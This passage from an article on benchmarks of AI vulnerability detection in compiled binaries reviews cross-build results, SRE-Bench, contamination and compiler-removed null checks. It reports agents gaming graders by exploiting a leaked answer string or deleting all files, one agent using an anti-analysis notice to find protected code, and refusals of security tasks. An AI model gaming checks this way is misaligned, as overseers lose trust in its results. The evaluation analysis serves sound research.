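| Source code, CVE text and patch | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Decompiled code only | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Decompiled code, CVE text and patch | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

If there were one question per CVE, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.24 about 95% of the time. So the models were slightly better than guessing on source code. On decompiled code they were no better than guessing, and Gemma was somewhat worse. Compilation can't be the main obstacle, because the scores were already poor on source code.

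Five models of very different ability all scored 0.26 or 0.27 on source code, which suggests that the questions limited the scores more than the models' ability did. Risse's team found that a function on its own often doesn't contain enough information to show that it is vulnerable. The 55 projects also average six CVEs each, so one of the four "wrong" functions may sometimes have had a real flaw, and a model that picked it would have got no credit.

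The low scores show that the models can't often have recognised the source code and recalled the CVE, even though these are public flaws in widely used libraries. A model that did so would have chosen correctly without any description. A model might still remember more once a prompt gives it the CVE's details.

Models score much higher with the CVE text and patch, but a patch quotes the lines that the programmers changed and usually names the function. On source code, a model can find those lines by matching text, so it is surprising that no model scored above 0.88. Decompiled code is harder to match because the names are different and the compiler has rearranged the statements, so a model has to use features such as constants, library calls and the order of the checks. The commercial models did this quite well, scoring 0.75 to 0.82. This skill is useful, but the model is comparing code with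 a known answer and doesn't have to discover the flaw.

### Searching a whole library

The second experiment gave an AI agent a whole stripped library to search. Binaries in the collection average about 6,000 functions, although many are much smaller. The agent had 14 read-only commands, which could list the library's strings and imports, find the functions that use them, decompile a function, and show its callers. The agent could not run the library or write its own code. Each run could last up to an hour, but in a sample of 100 runs the median run took 77 seconds and 26 turns.

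Only Qwen and Gemma acted as agents. In one condition they searched alone, without being told what the flaw was. In the other, they followed a written strategy from one of the five models, which had seen the CVE and the patch. Liu and colleagues scored the answers by Hit@k, the share of tasks in which a correct function is among the first *k* answers. The results for the Qwen agent were:

| Who wrote the strategy | Hit@1 | Hit@5 |
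|---|---|---|
| Nobody (agent alone) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement came from the information in the CVE and the patch. Qwen's score rose from 0.03 to 0.72 when it followed a strategy that Qwen itself had written after reading them. When Opus wrote the strategy instead, the score rose by only another 0.11.

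The model that wrote the strategies still mattered. The Qwen agent scored 0.38 with Gemma's strategies and 0.83 with Opus's, although both writers had the same material. The agent mattered at least as much, since the Gemma agent scored only 0.29 with Opus's strategies. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between the agents to Gemma's weaker use of tools, but they also ran Gemma in a more heavily compressed form and on different software, which may have contributed.

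Opus, GPT and Gemini wrote strategies but never searched a library themselves. The score of 0.03 therefore comes from a fairly small model and doesn't show how well the best models of the time could have searched unaided.

### The same strategies on other builds

For each CVE, Liu and colleagues used the build with the lowest optimisation level as the reference, apparently choosing one for each operating system when builds for both were available. They then had the Qwen agent follow the same strategies on the other affected binaries, sorted by how each differed from the reference.

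| Difference from the reference | CVEs | Binaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference builds) | 329 | 536 |
| Optimisation | 209 | 621 |
| Compiler | 263 | 979 |
| Operating system | 173 | 932 |
| Software version | 301 | 4,813 |
| "All" | 220 | 2,346 |

Hit@1 fell by 0.12 to 0.15 for the strategies from Qwen, Opus, GPT and Gemini. Opus's fell from 0.83 to about 0.7. Liu and colleagues left out Gemma's strategies, which had started much lower. They also left the Gemma agent out of their main results because its scores on the reference builds were too low to measure a decline.

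Hit@5 for Opus's strategies was also about 0.7 on the other binaries. So when a strategy failed there, the vulnerable function was usually missing from the agent's five answers. This looks more like an early error in the search than a poor final choice between suspicious functions.

The agent did worst on different versions of the software, even though a change of operating system altered the decompiled code most, with a CodeBLEU similarity of only about 0.29. This is surprising if the difficulty comes from how the code looks. Liu and colleagues conclude that all four strategy writers share a weakness in handling how software evolves.

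A new version, however, changes the source code as well as the build. Programmers may have split the function in two, changed its error messages or called it from somewhere else. Half of the 9,691 binaries that the agent searched in this experiment come from other versions. Another quarter belong to the "All" group, which presumably contains binaries that differ in every respect, including version. If Liu and colleagues gave every binary equal weight, the average mostly reflects changes of source and build together, and the effect of recompilation alone could be smaller or larger.

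The groups also contain different flaws. Only 173 CVEs have a build for the other operating system, while 301 have a build of another version, and the 173 may be easier to find. Differences between the flaws probably affected the results, because the agent did worse on the version group than on "All". If "All" includes a change of version plus several other changes, it should be at least as hard as the version group when the flaws are the same. Comparing only the CVEs that occur in every group would remove this problem, but a change of operating system would still always bring a change of compiler. SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test run by Vals AI, avoids such combined changes by varying one build property at a time.

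There is a further difficulty with calling the result transfer. Cross-build transfer means that success on one build carries over to another, but an average for each group doesn't show whether the agent succeeded on the same flaws. Suppose the same flaws had equal weight in both averages, with a hit rate of 0.83 on reference builds and 0.70 on the others. The agent missed 0.17 of the flaws on the reference builds. If it found all of those on the other builds, only 0.53 of the flaws would be successes on both. If it found none of them, the overlap would be the whole 0.70. The rate at which success carried over therefore lies between

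```
(0.70 − 0.17) / 0.83 = 0.64    and    0.70 / 0.83 = 0.84
```

The true figure is probably near the upper end, because a flaw that is easy to find in one build is likely to be easy to find in another. Liu and colleagues could calculate it from their records by counting, for each CVE, how often success on the reference build was followed by success on another build.

Part of the fall would have happened even with perfect strategies. The reference builds are the least optimised, so they tend to be the easiest to read, and in some optimised builds the compiler will have inlined the vulnerable function, leaving no separate function to find. Repeating a search on the same reference build might also give a different result, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

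### The case for understanding

Liu and colleagues argue that a strategy which captures the meaning of a vulnerability should still work when the binary changes. There are good reasons to think their strategies capture that meaning. The strategies kept roughly 80% to 85% of their success on binaries that were mostly new to both the writer and the agent. Addresses and placeholder names don't carry over between builds, and Windows and Linux code looks so different that fragments copied from the reference build would seldom help.

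Writing the strategies also took skill. A model had to work out what a source-code patch would become in machine code, predict which features another compiler would keep, and explain how to find them to an agent that had no information about the flaw. The gap between Gemma's 0.38 and Opus's 0.83 is hard to explain if the models were only copying strings, because Gemma could have copied them too.

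The result for operating systems also suggests that the strategies did not depend on the appearance of the decompiled code. If they had, the change that altered its appearance most should have reduced performance most.

Build-specific cues are therefore unlikely to explain most of the success. But features such as error messages and library calls also survive recompilation, and a writer who understands the program can use them as landmarks in a search that doesn't depend on the flaw. The prompts in Liu and colleagues' appendix show how much the strategies were likely to use such landmarks.

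### What the prompts asked for

Each strategy writer's prompt included the CVE number, the type of weakness, the description, the patch, and an analysis of the vulnerable function in the reference build and one other build. Liu and colleagues describe the strategies as written on the reference build, but the writer could compare the two builds and see what had stayed the same.

The prompt then included an instruction to rely on what was stable across both builds, with a list of examples that started with imported function names and string literals. It also required the strategy to work with other operating systems, compilers, optimisation levels and versions. This is sensible advice for finding a known flaw in many products, but it makes the test of transfer somewhat weaker, because the writer knows in advance what will change and is asked for a strategy that doesn't depend on it.

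The second build may also have been one of those the agent later searched. This would raise the scores only slightly, because there were on average 29 other binaries per CVE. The writer probably benefited more from learning which strings and calls had survived.

The effect is easy to see with `read_name` and its unchecked copy. A strategy for finding the function might lead the agent to these three commands:

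```
find_functions_referencing_string("bad name checksum")
find_callers_of_import("memcpy")
decompile(the function that appears in both results)
```

Suppose the agent runs them on four binaries, and in a later version the programmers changed the message to "name rejected" without fixing the flaw.

| Binary | Search for the message | Copy still unlimited? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, GCC, O0 | finds the function | yes |
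| Windows, MSVC | finds the function | yes |
| Later version, new wording | finds nothing | yes |
| Patched version | finds the function | no |

Liu and colleagues found that version changes did more harm than a change of operating system. This fits strategies that depend on features programmers choose and compilers leave alone. The Windows build looks completely different after decompilation, but the search works because the message is still there. The search fails on the later version, even though the code may look almost the same as the original.

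The pattern doesn't prove that the strategies worked this way. A new version can also change the code around a flaw, for example so that the check is missing from a different function, and a strategy based on the flaw itself could then fail. But reliance on strings and calls is a simple explanation, and the prompt included a specific request for them.

Besides landmarks, the prompt required a checklist for telling vulnerable code from fixed code, with questions such as whether a bounds check comes before a memory access. It also included a warning that some of the target binaries had been patched. Many strategies therefore probably contained flaw evidence. But the agent could score a hit without using that evidence, because the right function only had to be on the list, whether the agent went through the whole checklist or stopped after finding the message.

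Liu and colleagues report no scores on patched binaries, so their results don't show whether the checklists worked. The agent also had to return exactly five functions every time, so it could not report that the flaw had been fixed. This scoring would not penalize a method that ignored the flaw entirely, just as LineVul's score did not drop on Das's edits that kept the flaw.

The agent had instructions not to add its own vulnerability analysis, so its success is weak evidence that it can reason about flaws. Any reasoning about the flaw mostly took place earlier, when the writer turned a known patch into a set of searches. The agent had to understand the commands and judge whether a result matched the description, which takes less skill than finding a flaw.

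The median run took 26 turns, which suggests that the searches involved more than looking up a message, since finding a single unique string would have taken far fewer. But the agent may have spent many of those turns paging through lists, and the sample doesn't separate guided runs from unguided ones. A better check would be to repeat the experiment with the strings hidden. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison, nor one without imported names. If hits fell from 0.83 to 0.3, that would show the agent had mostly been following landmarks such as strings, whereas hits near 0.8 would be much stronger evidence that it understood the code.

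### Finding a function without judging it

Another way to judge the guided scores is to compare them with those of a conventional program that has similar information but cannot reason about flaws. *Behavioral Containment* (Yang, Luo and Li, 2026) presents such a program, SBIND, which takes a function's source code and looks for the compiled version in a stripped binary. SBIND contains no language model or other learned component.

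SBIND traces paths from the start of a source function to each of its exits and lists the operations on each path, such as memory reads, comparisons and calls. It does the same for every function that Ghidra recovers from the binary, then looks for the one whose paths contain the source function's operations in the same order. Extra operations in between count only slightly against a match, because a compiler may have added them or inlined another function.

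Rare operations get more weight than common ones. In an example from the XML library libxml2, a memory access has a weight of 1.24, while a call to the exported function `xmlFreeNodeList` has a weight of 7.07. SBIND ranks the correct function first among 2,330 candidates, but when Yang and colleagues treat calls to the library's exported functions as anonymous, it drops to fourth. Stripping leaves the names of these few functions in place, and without them the result is a miss under Hit@1. The libraries in ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY may also contain names that help in this way.

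In 32,008 searches of stripped binaries, SBIND ranked the correct function first 77.87% of the time. The binaries were built with GCC and Clang for four types of processor, each at optimisation levels O0 and O2. Accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point between the compilers, but fell from 89% at O0 to 66% at O2.

These figures show that a program can find most functions again in unfamiliar builds with no representation of what a vulnerability is. A hit rate of around 0.7 or 0.8 in guided search is therefore weak evidence that a language model understands the flaw. The figures aren't directly comparable with the Qwen agent's, because SBIND's test programs had at most 558 candidate functions each, far fewer than many of the libraries in ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY, and SBIND had the function's complete source.

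Yang and colleagues also tested whether SBIND could tell vulnerable binaries from patched ones, using 26 CVEs in four projects. Of 208 stripped binaries, it located the right function in 158 and gave the right verdict on 152, compared with about 104 expected from guessing. Its F1 score was 0.70, but calling every binary vulnerable would score 0.67, because half of them were. On the video software FFmpeg, SBIND recognised only 4 of 24 vulnerable binaries. Comparing behaviour worked well for finding functions but much less well for deciding whether they still had the flaw.

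*Locate, Then Reason* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why. A fix in the network tool tcpdump raised two length checks from 8 bytes to 12 and changed almost nothing else. An agent that finds this function gets the same mark for location whether the checks require 8 bytes or 12, although only the 12-byte version is safe. In the paper's optimised build, GCC also inlined the function into a much larger one, so the two numbers are a tiny part of the code a model would have to read.

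Wang and colleagues also point out a conflict between the two tasks. Researchers train similarity tools to treat different builds of a function as the same, which means ignoring small differences in the code. A security patch is often a small difference too, so a tool that gets better at ignoring compiler changes may also become more likely to miss a patch. Their system, PatchAlign, therefore uses a similarity search to find likely matches and then has a language model compare them with the vulnerable and patched versions.

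The same conflict could affect strategies written by language models. A strategy that works on every build because it uses only a message and two library calls will work equally well on the patched version. Good transfer across builds may therefore show that the strategy doesn't depend on the flaw.

### Too few unaided successes to transfer

Unguided search would be a better test of whether a model reasons about flaws, because the model has no description to match. Liu and colleagues report transfer only for guided search because the unguided scores were too low to show a decline. The Qwen agent put the right function first for 3% of CVEs, or about ten of 329. If its successes declined at the same rate as in guided search, it would lose only one or two of the ten, too few to distinguish from chance.

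The agent did somewhat better than you would expect from the 3%. Its five answers included the right function 12% of the time, while five random guesses in a library of several thousand functions would almost never include it. This suggests that the agent was doing more than picking at random, but it isn't necessarily evidence of reasoning, because guessing is easier in small libraries and some functions look suspicious because they handle complicated input.

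The scoring may also have missed some real discoveries. Liu and colleagues told the agent to find a vulnerability without saying which, but gave credit only for the function affected by a particular CVE. An old version of a library often has several known flaws and probably some unknown ones, and if the agent found one of those instead, its answer counted as wrong. A fairer test of unguided search would accept any flaw that the researchers could confirm.

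Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, used that kind of scoring with newer models. Their agents received one component of Windows at a time and no hint about where to look. An agent got credit for a flaw only if it wrote a program that crashed Windows and explained the cause. The researchers' system repeated the crash on fresh virtual machines. Seven models searched 12 components, and each model could use up to three million output tokens per component. GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws, Claude Opus 5 found 56, and the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, found four.

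Most of these searches had access to function names. In a separate run without them, GPT-6 Sol still found 44 flaws with two million tokens per component. The near-zero scores of spring 2026 therefore don't mean that language models in general can't find flaws in binaries without guidance. The agents in the Windows study had much more time, could run experiments on a live system, and were mostly stronger models, so the studies don't show how much each of these advantages helped.

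Trained detectors can also work without a description of the flaw. Grasso and colleagues report a macro F1 score of 0.61 for detectors tested on familiar projects, where 3% of functions were vulnerable. Macro F1 averages the scores for the vulnerable and secure classes, so a detector that called every function secure would score about 0.49. Researchers could test whether this modest advantage persists across builds, but the study's dataset has only one compiler and one optimisation level.

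Kim, Lee and their co-authors ran the agents' crash-triggering programs on a version of Windows released nine months later, where 146 distinct flaws still caused a crash. This shows that the flaws had survived, but it doesn't test detection, because the agents didn't have to find them again. A test of transfer would give the same agent each version separately, with no memory of its first search, and check whether it found the same flaws in both.

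Nobody appears to have replicated Liu and colleagues' benchmark or published a reply to it. Three of the researchers have since tested language models that turn decompiled code into cleaner C, in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026). The strongest model used to rewrite Ghidra's output raised the share of functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but lowered the share that behaved like the original from 74% to 62%. In a separate set of 287 vulnerable functions, up to a tenth of the flaws no longer caused a crash after a model had rewritten the code.

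This is a reason to be careful about having a language model tidy up builds to make them easier to compare. The model might add a length check that the original program never had, and a detector that then called the function safe would be right about the rewritten code but wrong about the binary. In the cross-build benchmark, Liu and colleagues gave their agents Ghidra's ordinary output, which is harder to read but much less likely to omit the flaw.

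## Do stronger agents still lean on names and familiar programs?

SRE-Bench (Spence et al., August 2026, later revised) measures how well AI agents understand compiled programs. It does not test vulnerability detection, but an agent that can't work out what a binary does is unlikely to reason well about its flaws. SRE-Bench also separates the effects of different build settings much better than the detection studies do.

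The benchmark's designers wrote 19 programs from scratch in C, C++, Rust and Go and have kept them private. The programs average about 16,900 lines of source code and yield 262 binaries with six tasks each, or 1,572 in total. In one group, the agent receives a file compressor without its decompressor and has to write one that restores six archives byte for byte. In the other groups, the agent has to write a client for an undocumented network protocol, trigger hidden behaviours in a game, clean up after simulated malware without damaging the user's files, or take control of a fictional microcontroller. Software grades the results by checking whether they work, so the agent gets no credit for a plausible description of the binary.

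### Eight builds of the same program

Spence and colleagues compiled 16 of the programs with and without optimisation, with and without stripping, and with static and dynamic linking. They built each program once in every combination, giving eight builds per program and 128 in all. To measure the effect of stripping, they can compare 64 stripped binaries with 64 unstripped ones from the same programs, with the same mix of other settings. Liu and colleagues' groups of builds did not allow such a clean comparison.

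Eight models took the public version of the test. The table shows how much of their score they lost.

| Models | Lost to optimisation | Lost to stripping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | almost nothing | nothing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 | almost nothing | 10–15% |
| GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.5, GLM-5.2 | 17–41% | 50–71% |

Optimisation mattered for the weaker models, but for the four strongest it was close to what test makers call an incidental, a feature that doesn't affect difficulty. Spence and colleagues describe its effect as negligible for agents in general, because none of the first five models they tested lost more than 0.39 points out of six. But GLM-5.2 averaged only 0.21 points over the whole benchmark, so even a large relative loss would be small in points.

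Stripping lowered scores more. GPT-5.5 fell from 2.53 points to 1.14, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.48 points. Spence and colleagues conclude that current agents rely far less on analyzing the instructions than on names, which let them label the parts of a program and reason about it in ordinary language. That conclusion fits the four weakest models well and the next three only loosely. It doesn't fit GPT-6 Astra, which did just as well without the names.

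An equal score doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra ignores names when it has them. It was close to full marks, so there was little room for names to help. An agent may also make up for missing names by working longer. The public leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), lists the score and cost of individual runs, apparently by GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the averages for the four programs written in C, with 16 runs in each row:

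| Builds | Score out of 6 | Cost per binary |
|---|---|---|
| Names kept | 5.56 | $12.66 |
| Stripped | 5.31 | $27.49 |
| Not optimised | 5.50 | $18.97 |
| Optimised | 5.38 | $21.18 |

Stripping lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 5% but more than doubled the cost. The score alone understates how much the model relies on names in C programs, since it does a lot of extra work to replace them.

Relying on a name is also different from recognising a program. A function name such as `decode_block` summarises what the function does, so removing it tests whether the agent can work that out from the code. That is a fair test for stripped binaries. A model can't have recognised a published program from these names, because the programs are private.

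Imported library names seem to matter less. Static linking, which normally removes them, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only 0.04 points. The model averaged 4.69 on the 16 unprotected binaries that were optimised, stripped and statically linked, about the same as its average over all 128 unprotected binaries. Those 16 also lack the program's own names. Liu and colleagues advised their models to rely on imported names, but an agent with a debugger and several hours can evidently work without them.

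Another 128 binaries are protected against analysis, for example by keeping code encrypted until it runs. Protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 and Claude Opus 5's from 3.07 to 0.33, although GPT-6 Astra still averaged 5.73. Success across ordinary builds therefore poorly predicts how most of these models would perform on a program whose author wants to hide something.

### Two readings of the same result

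Liu and colleagues took success across builds as a sign of understanding. *SRE-Bench*, a project page from Columbia University's DAPLab, concludes nearly the opposite. It cites the agents' insensitivity to optimisation and static linking as a sign of "pattern-matching over genuine semantic reasoning", because human analysts find both changes difficult.

That inference is weak, because steady scores across builds could come from understanding, pattern-matching or good tools. An agent that fully understood a program would score the same at every optimisation level. The decompiler also removes some of the differences between builds before the model sees the code, and an agent that runs the program can watch its behaviour, which optimisation should leave unchanged.

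The tasks provide better evidence. An agent might recognise part of a private compressor as a variant of a well-known algorithm, but to write a decompressor that restores the files, it would still have to work out how the designers had changed that algorithm and combined it with others. A high score on this task is therefore hard to get without a lot of analysis, whichever build the agent receives.

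*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) found a similar gap between weak and strong models in an older generation. It tested whether they could simplify decompiled code that had been deliberately obscured. Standard models tended to do worse on heavily optimised code and on code for processors other than Intel-type ones. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, held up better. However, the test programs were solutions to public programming exercises. A model that recognises bubble sort, a textbook sorting method, can write a clean version from memory without untangling the obscured code.

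### A familiar program among private ones

Spence and colleagues kept their programs private to avoid *contamination*, the presence of a test's programs or answers in a model's training data. They argue that even a vague memory of a program undermines a reverse-engineering test, because an analyst who knows roughly what a program is for also knows what to look for in it.

To check whether this precaution was necessary, they gave two models three compressors, each in the same eight unprotected builds. The first, "Minimal", is a private program of about 1,100 lines. The second is gzip, which has been public for decades, with about 200 important lines changed. The third, RevCompress, is the benchmark's own large, private compressor.

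| Program | Model | Builds fully solved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 min |
| Minimal | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 min |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 min |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 min |
| RevCompress | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 min |
| RevCompress | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 min |

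The small program shows that a task isn't hard just because its program is private. Spence and colleagues conclude from the gzip result that recognition can replace analysis, since the models needed hardly more effort for a real, widely used program than for a toy one.

Familiarity probably helped a great deal, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Gzip relies on one compression method, while RevCompress tries several on each block of data and adds its own error correction. Gzip may have been easier to solve partly because it is simpler. Testing a private program of gzip's size and complexity would separate the two explanations.

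Memory alone can't explain the results either. With 200 important lines changed, an ordinary gzip decompressor would presumably fail on the archives, so the models had to find the changes and adapt to them. Repeating the usual answer would not have worked, as in Wu and colleagues' base-9 arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 16 runs, which suggests they combined what they remembered with some analysis.

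Both models solved all eight builds of gzip, a program they almost certainly knew. On their own, these results would show perfect transfer across optimisation, stripping and linking, with no sign that familiarity had contributed. Its contribution became visible only when the models were tested on the unfamiliar compressor. A vulnerability benchmark built from public libraries can hide the effect of familiarity in the same way, however many times its designers recompile the code.

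Writing unfamiliar programs takes a lot of work. SRE-Bench took more than 5,000 hours of expert time, and its 19 programs are still a small sample. To keep the programs unfamiliar, its designers never release the specifications, and in their paper they replace the names of critical algorithms with those of similar ones. But every test sends parts of the binaries to the company that runs the model, so the programs will stay unfamiliar only if those companies keep this material out of their training data.

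### Clues inside private programs

A private program can still contain text that reveals its answers. While developing the benchmark, Spence and colleagues ran agents against unfinished programs, with the real grader switched on, to look for ways to score without doing the analysis. That was how they found the leftover string that named a hidden behaviour and let an agent skip the analysis.

Such a string is a cue that stays the same across builds, so a cross-build comparison would not have revealed the leak. The designers check each build for similar leaks. They also encode the game's text and many of its important constants so that these are readable only while the program runs, and they have added decoys that resemble the hidden behaviours.

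The audits exposed a different shortcut in the malware tasks, where an agent could remove every trace of the malware by deleting everything. The grader now adds harmless files that the cleanup tool must leave alone. Like a patched twin, these files make an indiscriminate answer wrong.

Spence and colleagues accidentally created another clue when they experimented with adding notices to some protected programs to ask AI agents not to analyse them. Capable agents quickly identified the notices as having no effect. In one configuration, an agent used a notice as a reference point to find the protected code.

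### Scores with and without limits

In the public evaluation, every agent used a single command line, with at most 500 steps and six hours per binary. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks for 31.5% of the graded binaries. The revised paper adds results from internal evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which Spence and colleagues call "unconstrained". The table gives the share of the 262 binaries for which each model completed all six tasks.

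| Model | Reasoning effort | One attempt | At least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | maximum | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | low | 52.3% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | maximum | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | maximum | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | maximum | 53.9% | 61.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol used maximum effort in both evaluations, yet it solved 55.8% in one and 31.5% in the other. The limits and tools around a model can evidently matter as much as a change of model. The wording of the task matters too, since adding a sentence on how the grader judges malware cleanup raised Claude Opus 5.5's result from 76.3% to 82.1%. Those 5.8 points had been lost to misunderstanding the task, which Messick would call irrelevant difficulty.

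The figure for four attempts counts a binary as solved if the private grader accepts any of the four answers, but an analyst in the field has no such grader and would have to choose among them. GPT-6 Astra gave both right and wrong answers for 69 of the 262 binaries.

Results on those 69 binaries also vary by chance. The published counts imply that two attempts by GPT-6 Astra on the same binary would have different outcomes about 15% of the time. With one attempt on each of two builds, roughly that share of programs would appear to be affected by the build even if the build made no difference. Researchers need repeated attempts on the same build before they can attribute a failure to recompilation.

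Refusals also make the public scores harder to interpret. Only 181 of GPT-6 Astra's 262 public runs produced a grade, apparently because it declined many tasks on security grounds. None of the 181 involved a game or firmware. Spence and colleagues leave ungraded runs out of their averages, while Vals AI counts them as zero. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on five of the six firmware binaries and no grade on the other, so its firmware average is 6.00 by the first method and 5.00 by the second.

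The second method caps GPT-6 Astra's score at 69%, regardless of its ability. The first method probably overstates its performance, because games were among its hardest tasks. In the unconstrained evaluation, it fully solved games written in Rust in only 35.9% of attempts. The finding that stripping did not reduce GPT-6 Astra's performance comes from the public runs, so it covers protocols, compressors and malware but no games.

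*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when several independent testers tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters refused some of their prompts and passed others to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Rerouted answers are harder to notice than refusals, and a score that includes them partly measures the wrong model. Something similar may have affected Claude Fable 5.1, which averaged only 0.31 points out of six on SRE-Bench's protected binaries, slightly below Claude Opus 5.

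### New flaws in closed-source software

SRE-Bench avoids familiar programs by using invented ones. Memory also has less influence when a model searches a real closed-source product without guidance and finds a flaw that nobody has reported. Kim, Lee and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Windows, and AI companies have described similar finds.

In April 2026, Anthropic explained how it used Claude Mythos Preview on stripped binaries. The model first reconstructed plausible source code. Anthropic then gave it both the reconstruction and the original binary, and asked it to find vulnerabilities and check them against the binary where appropriate. That check is a sensible precaution against errors in the reconstruction.

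Anthropic reported previously unknown flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in smartphone firmware. Because no vendor had yet released a fix, Anthropic withheld the details but published cryptographic fingerprints of two reports, which will let readers confirm later that the reports existed at the time. It gave no success rate for binaries and no count of false alarms, so the findings show that the method can work, but not how often.

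Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) followed in October, with examples from an unreleased model, including some in Windows and Apple's Safari browser. Windows is closed source, but Apple publishes the code of Safari's main engine, so finding a flaw in Safari isn't necessarily evidence of skill with binaries.

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model met its objective in 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some challenges could involve known vulnerabilities, but others led to new ones. On an up-to-date mobile device, GPT-6 Astra reverse-engineered system components and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them.

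Finding a really new flaw rules out the simplest form of memory, in which the model recognises a program and repeats a published report, because the flaw has no CVE entry to recall. But it is hard to establish that a flaw is really new. Closed-source products often contain old copies of open-source libraries, and a flaw that is new to the product's vendor may have been public for years in the library. Outsiders can't check this until the companies release the details.

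A new flaw can still be of a familiar type. The text-message flaw is a missing permission check, one of the most common mistakes in software. A model could have found it by looking for operations that change data without their own permission check. Recognizing a flaw pattern in this way, rather than a particular program, is arguably part of the skill that a vulnerability test should measure.

Finding flaws that follow no standard pattern would be stronger evidence of reasoning. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. To find one, a model has to infer the rule and notice the violation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that this work uncovered new flaws in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler. However,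 Linux and the Rust compiler are open source, so the flaws found in them show little about how well models infer such rules from machine code.

The companies don't report whether a model could find the same flaw again in another build. Outsiders can't recompile closed-source software, but vendors often release one version of a product for several processor types, and they eventually release a fixed version. A company could run a fresh search on each of these. If the model reported the flaw in the builds for two processor types but not in the fixed version, that would be much better evidence that it was responding to the flaw itself.

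## Is it still the same flaw after recompilation?

Running the same search on several builds is a fair test only if every build contains the flaw. This is usually true for `read_name`, since recompiling doesn't normally add the missing length check. But the compiler creates or removes some flaws, so they exist in one build and not in another. A model that reports such a flaw in one build and calls the other safe may be right both times, but a benchmark that gives every build the same label will count one of those answers as a mistake.

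### A check that the compiler deletes

The C standard doesn't define the result of certain operations, such as dividing by zero, adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store, or reading through a null pointer (one that points to nothing). Programmers call this *undefined behaviour*. It exists partly because processors differ. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of shifting the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places, which produces 0 on ARM processors and 1 on Intel-type ones. To make the results agree, a compiler would have to add a test to almost every shift. Under the C standard, programmers are responsible for avoiding such operations, and compilers may optimise on the assumption that they never happen.

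In July 2009 the security researcher Brad Spengler disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel that depended on this assumption. The Register (2009) reported that it affected versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1. The faulty code was in a driver for virtual network devices. Simplified and with plainer names, it looked like this:

```c
int poll_device(struct device *dev)
{
    struct socket *s = dev->socket;   /* reads through dev */
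    if (dev == NULL)                  /* checks dev too late */
        return ERROR;
    /* carries on, using what dev points to */
}
```

The programmer put the read above the check. An optimising compiler can then reason as follows:

1. The first line reads through `dev`.
2. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so `dev` can't be null.
3. The comparison on the next line is therefore always false.
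4. The program can never reach `return ERROR`, so the comparison and the return can both go.

A decompiler would show roughly this:

```
O0 build                          O2 build

lVar1 = *(param_1 + 24);          lVar1 = *(param_1 + 24);
if (param_1 == 0)                 /* carries on */
    return 8;
/* carries on */
```

Reading from address zero normally causes a crash, because operating systems keep no memory there. However, Corbet (2009), in *Null pointers, one month later*, explains that a program could ask Linux to put memory at that address, and the kernel would then read whatever the program had stored there. The late check in the O0 build would still catch the null pointer and return an error, but in the O2 build the kernel carried on with data the attacker had supplied.

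Wang and colleagues count the driver code as a bug even without optimisation, because a null pointer would normally crash the process using it. So the O0 build has a flaw too, but a milder one. It counts as "vulnerable" if the label means "uses a pointer before checking it", but not if it means "lets an attacker get past the check".

The two builds also give a model different evidence. The O0 code dereferences a pointer and then checks whether it is null, an inconsistency that a careful reader could notice. The O2 build is more dangerous but harder to recognise as flawed, because it dereferences the pointer without a check, as thousands of harmless functions do, and nothing in the code suggests that the pointer might be null.

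Wang and colleagues tried this pattern and five others on 12 compiler families. For some of these compilers, the table gives the lowest optimisation level at which each one deleted a check. The last two columns cover checks for a number that has grown too large and wrapped around to a small one.

| Compiler | Null check after use | `p + 100 < p` (pointer) | `x + 100 < x` (signed integer) |
|---|---|---|---|
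| GCC 2.95.3 (2001) | kept | kept | O1 |
| GCC 3.4.6 (2006) | O2 | kept | O1 |
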